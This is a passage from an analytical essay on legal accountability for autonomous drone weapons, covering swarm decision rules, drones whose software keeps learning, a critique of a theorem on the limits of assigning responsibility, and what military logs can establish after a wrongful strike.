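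An army can have excellent records and still fail this test. Suppose that the engineer who knew about the drones' trouble with buses didn't know where the army would use them, and that the warning never reached the commander. The records identify both of them, yet neither could have foreseen the attack on the bus. The army could fix this by requiring such warnings to reach the commander before he can launch. If he launches anyway, the person who made the decision also knew about the problem.

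Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which comments on the UN draft, similarly insists that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. This seems right for the person who launches a weapon, but too strong as a general claim. A minister who sends untested drones into a city can be held accountable for that decision even if nobody controls the drones afterwards.

The tracing condition also differs from a general's promise to accept any blame that arises, because the condition depends on what she understands about the machines or could have found out. She can make the promise without knowing anything about them.

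### Who decides in a swarm

When several drones attack together, the rule for combining their observations affects who can be held responsible for the attack. Oktenli describes three designs and links each to operations in Ukraine.

In one design, a small group of drones attacks only if every drone's own threshold for identifying a target is met. Oktenli thinks responsibility is easy to trace here because a human confirmation is recorded for each drone. The small Ukrainian teams he has in mind do record these confirmations, but the rule does not guarantee them, since five drones could all reach their thresholds without any person looking at the target.

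In another design, many drones set out and the operation succeeds if enough of them arrive. No single drone's behaviour shows whether the attack was lawful, so the records have to capture what the whole group did. In the last design, one drone leads and the others follow. This makes the decision easy to find, but an enemy can deceive the whole swarm by deceiving the leader. An investigator then has to ask whether the person who instructed the lead drone understood what the followers would do.

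A calculation shows how much the rule matters. Suppose that five drones each have a 10% chance of mistaking a bus for a troop carrier and a 90% chance of recognising a real troop carrier, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote represents the group design.

| Rule | Chance of attacking a bus | Chance of attacking a real troop carrier |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
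| At least three must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| The leader decides | 10% | 90% |

With these figures, the majority rule is better than the leader rule in both respects. An army that chose the leader rule would need another reason, such as less radio traffic between the drones. It would also have accepted about twelve times the risk to buses. If the drones run the same software and make the same mistakes, the difference between the rules could almost disappear.

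Oktenli concludes that engineers and commanders determine, when they design the swarm, where a human makes the decision, and that a commander cannot later find a decision that the design never required. He wants the legal review of a new weapon to state where a human exercises judgement in each way of using it. But choosing the rule is itself a human decision. If someone picked the leader rule after seeing a table like this one, the record of that choice identifies a person who knowingly accepted the risk. That person may be an engineer, though, and the law of war crimes rarely applies to engineers.

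For comparison, Oktenli mentions Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, which used roughly 100 drones. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so even an operation of that size can have a person controlling every strike.

### Weapons that keep learning

Records and approvals refer to a particular version of a weapon. If the weapon changes itself after testing, the approval no longer describes what the commander launches.

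Suppose an army tests a drone 300 times and it never attacks the wrong target. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a perfect result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The army can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1% in conditions like those of the tests. If the drone adjusts its software every night using the data it collected that day, the results of the 300 tests are not certain to apply to the new version, and the army would need another 300 to be equally confident. After a wrongful attack, the testers may be able to say truthfully that they approved different software, and the commander that she relied on their approval.

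To prevent this, the December draft says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This covers a drone that extends its own search area, but it may not cover one that keeps the instruction to attack tanks while the way its software recognises a tank gradually changes. Another provision helps with that case by asking states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. But if the weapon makes a small change every night, someone has to decide when the changes have become significant.

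Governments disagreed about how strict the requirements should be. Pakistan thought that reviewing modifications mattered more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapon. The United States wanted to limit these reviews to changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter when it may lawfully be used. Türkiye warned that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and asked to add the word "adequately". The request is reasonable because no weapon is absolutely predictable, but the added word does not specify how often an army must repeat its tests.

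An army can keep most of the benefits of learning by training its drones' software away from the battle. The drones collect data, engineers at the base train and test a new version, and a named officer approves it before use. The log then records which version each drone carried. Training and testing may take days, and an enemy can repaint its vehicles overnight. The pressure to skip the tests will be strongest when the old version has begun to fail. Even then, an investigator can identify the officer who decided to release an untested version.

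### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of humans and AI systems no amount of record-keeping can help. They present a mathematical theorem according to which, above a certain level of machine autonomy, nobody can assign responsibility in a way that meets four conditions:

- A person or machine bears responsibility only for outcomes it helped to cause.
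- Its share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given what it did and knew.
- At least one share must be large enough to matter.
- The shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem applies to a group in which humans and machines influence one another in a feedback loop. It assumes that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would want and a policy of its own, and that the loop settles into a stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. *Executive autonomy* is how often the machine does something its supervisor would not approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two for each machine and call the lowest product in the loop *Λ*.

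The proof takes a few steps. Some outcomes, they argue, arise only from the loop, so nobody outside it can bear any responsibility for them. Each member of the loop depends on machines whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, so it can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − *Λ*. Its share of responsibility has the same limit. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*), which is less than 1 whenever

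*Λ* > 1 − 1/*n*

Suppose an officer works in a loop with two programs, each scoring 0.9 for both kinds of autonomy. *Λ* is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above the threshold of about 0.67 for three members. Each member can bear at most 0.19 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.57, which leaves at least 0.43 that nobody can bear.

Much of military command does not fit these assumptions. A commander who launches a drone and cannot contact it again is in a one-way chain, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say that such chains always allow a legitimate assignment. A loop exists when drones report back and the commander redirects them, or when a targeting program learns from an officer's approvals. Oddly, this means the theorem could rule out a legitimate assignment when a commander stays in contact with her drones, but not when she cannot contact them after launch.

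The threshold is also very high. Even in the smallest loop, one officer and one machine, *Λ* has to exceed 0.5. Since neither kind of autonomy can be more than 1, the machine's executive autonomy must also exceed 0.5. By the paper's definition, this means that more than half the time the machine would act in ways its supervisor would not approve. If an army fielded such a weapon, whoever kept it in service would be the obvious person to hold responsible.

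That person might be a general outside the loop, whom the proof excludes because she supposedly has no effect on the outcome. This is rarely true in an army, since a general who could have kept the drones on the ground affects everything they do. If she receives reports and gives orders in response, she belongs to the loop, and adding her raises the threshold, which is 0.9 for a loop of ten members. Adding people makes responsibility easier to assign in the theorem, because each new person can carry a small share, but it usually makes the task harder for a prosecutor, who has to prove each person's part.

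The condition about foresight causes the most serious problem. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man could foresee the death with a probability of only 1/6, so under this condition he could bear only a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody else bears any. The conditions therefore conflict even when no machine is involved. Any court would hold the man fully responsible, because it would ask whether the risk was justified as well as how large it was.

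Courts also don't need shares of responsibility that add up to 1. Two soldiers who plan a murder together can both be fully guilty, and the American military punished 16 people after Kunduz without dividing the blame into shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention that civil courts can hold several defendants liable together for a single harm, and they see such shared arrangements as the alternative above their threshold. Their simulations of 3,000 artificial groups agree with the theorem, but they test the mathematics, not whether real institutions work this way. The theorem shows that one strict way of dividing responsibility can fail, not that an army cannot find anyone to punish.

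### From a name to a fault

A log can show who did what, but a sanction for carelessness also depends on what that person should have done. The table shows what an investigator could learn from different records of the same strike.

| Record | What it can show | What the investigator still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Launch order | Who approved the attack, when and within which limits | Whether the risk was reasonable given what she knew |
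| Images shown on her screen | What information she had | Whether she had the time and training to understand it |
| Software version and test results | Which errors the army already knew about | Who should have kept that version out of use |
| The drone's sensor log | What the drone detected | Whether this matched what was really there |
| Staffing and workload | How long each check could take | Who set the pace, and whether they had good reason to |

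The last of these records may matter most, but armies are likely to keep them separately from the others, if they keep them at all. If the log shows that an officer spent 20 seconds on each target for a whole shift, it is also evidence against whoever set that pace. A board that looks only at her entries will hold her responsible every time, and she becomes the crumple zone that Elish described.

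Detailed records can also clear people of blame. If the log shows that an officer opened a recent image, queried the label and received a wrong answer from headquarters, a board has good grounds not to punish her and to question headquarters instead. But if officers learn that every entry will count against them, they may stop recording doubts, or approve targets by telephone to avoid leaving a record.

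Records cannot identify a culprit when there is none. If a drone hits a bus even though everyone tested, checked and warned as they should have, a perfect log will prove that they did, and the victims' families will at least learn what happened.

The army usually holds the records and may be reluctant to show them to outsiders. The UN draft required only internal mechanisms for investigation, and Russia objected even to those. An officer's ministry may therefore be able to identify her when no one outside it can. To avoid this, a government could deposit encrypted copies of its logs with a court or parliamentary committee, which could open them after a suspected wrongful killing without revealing anything to the enemy during the fighting.
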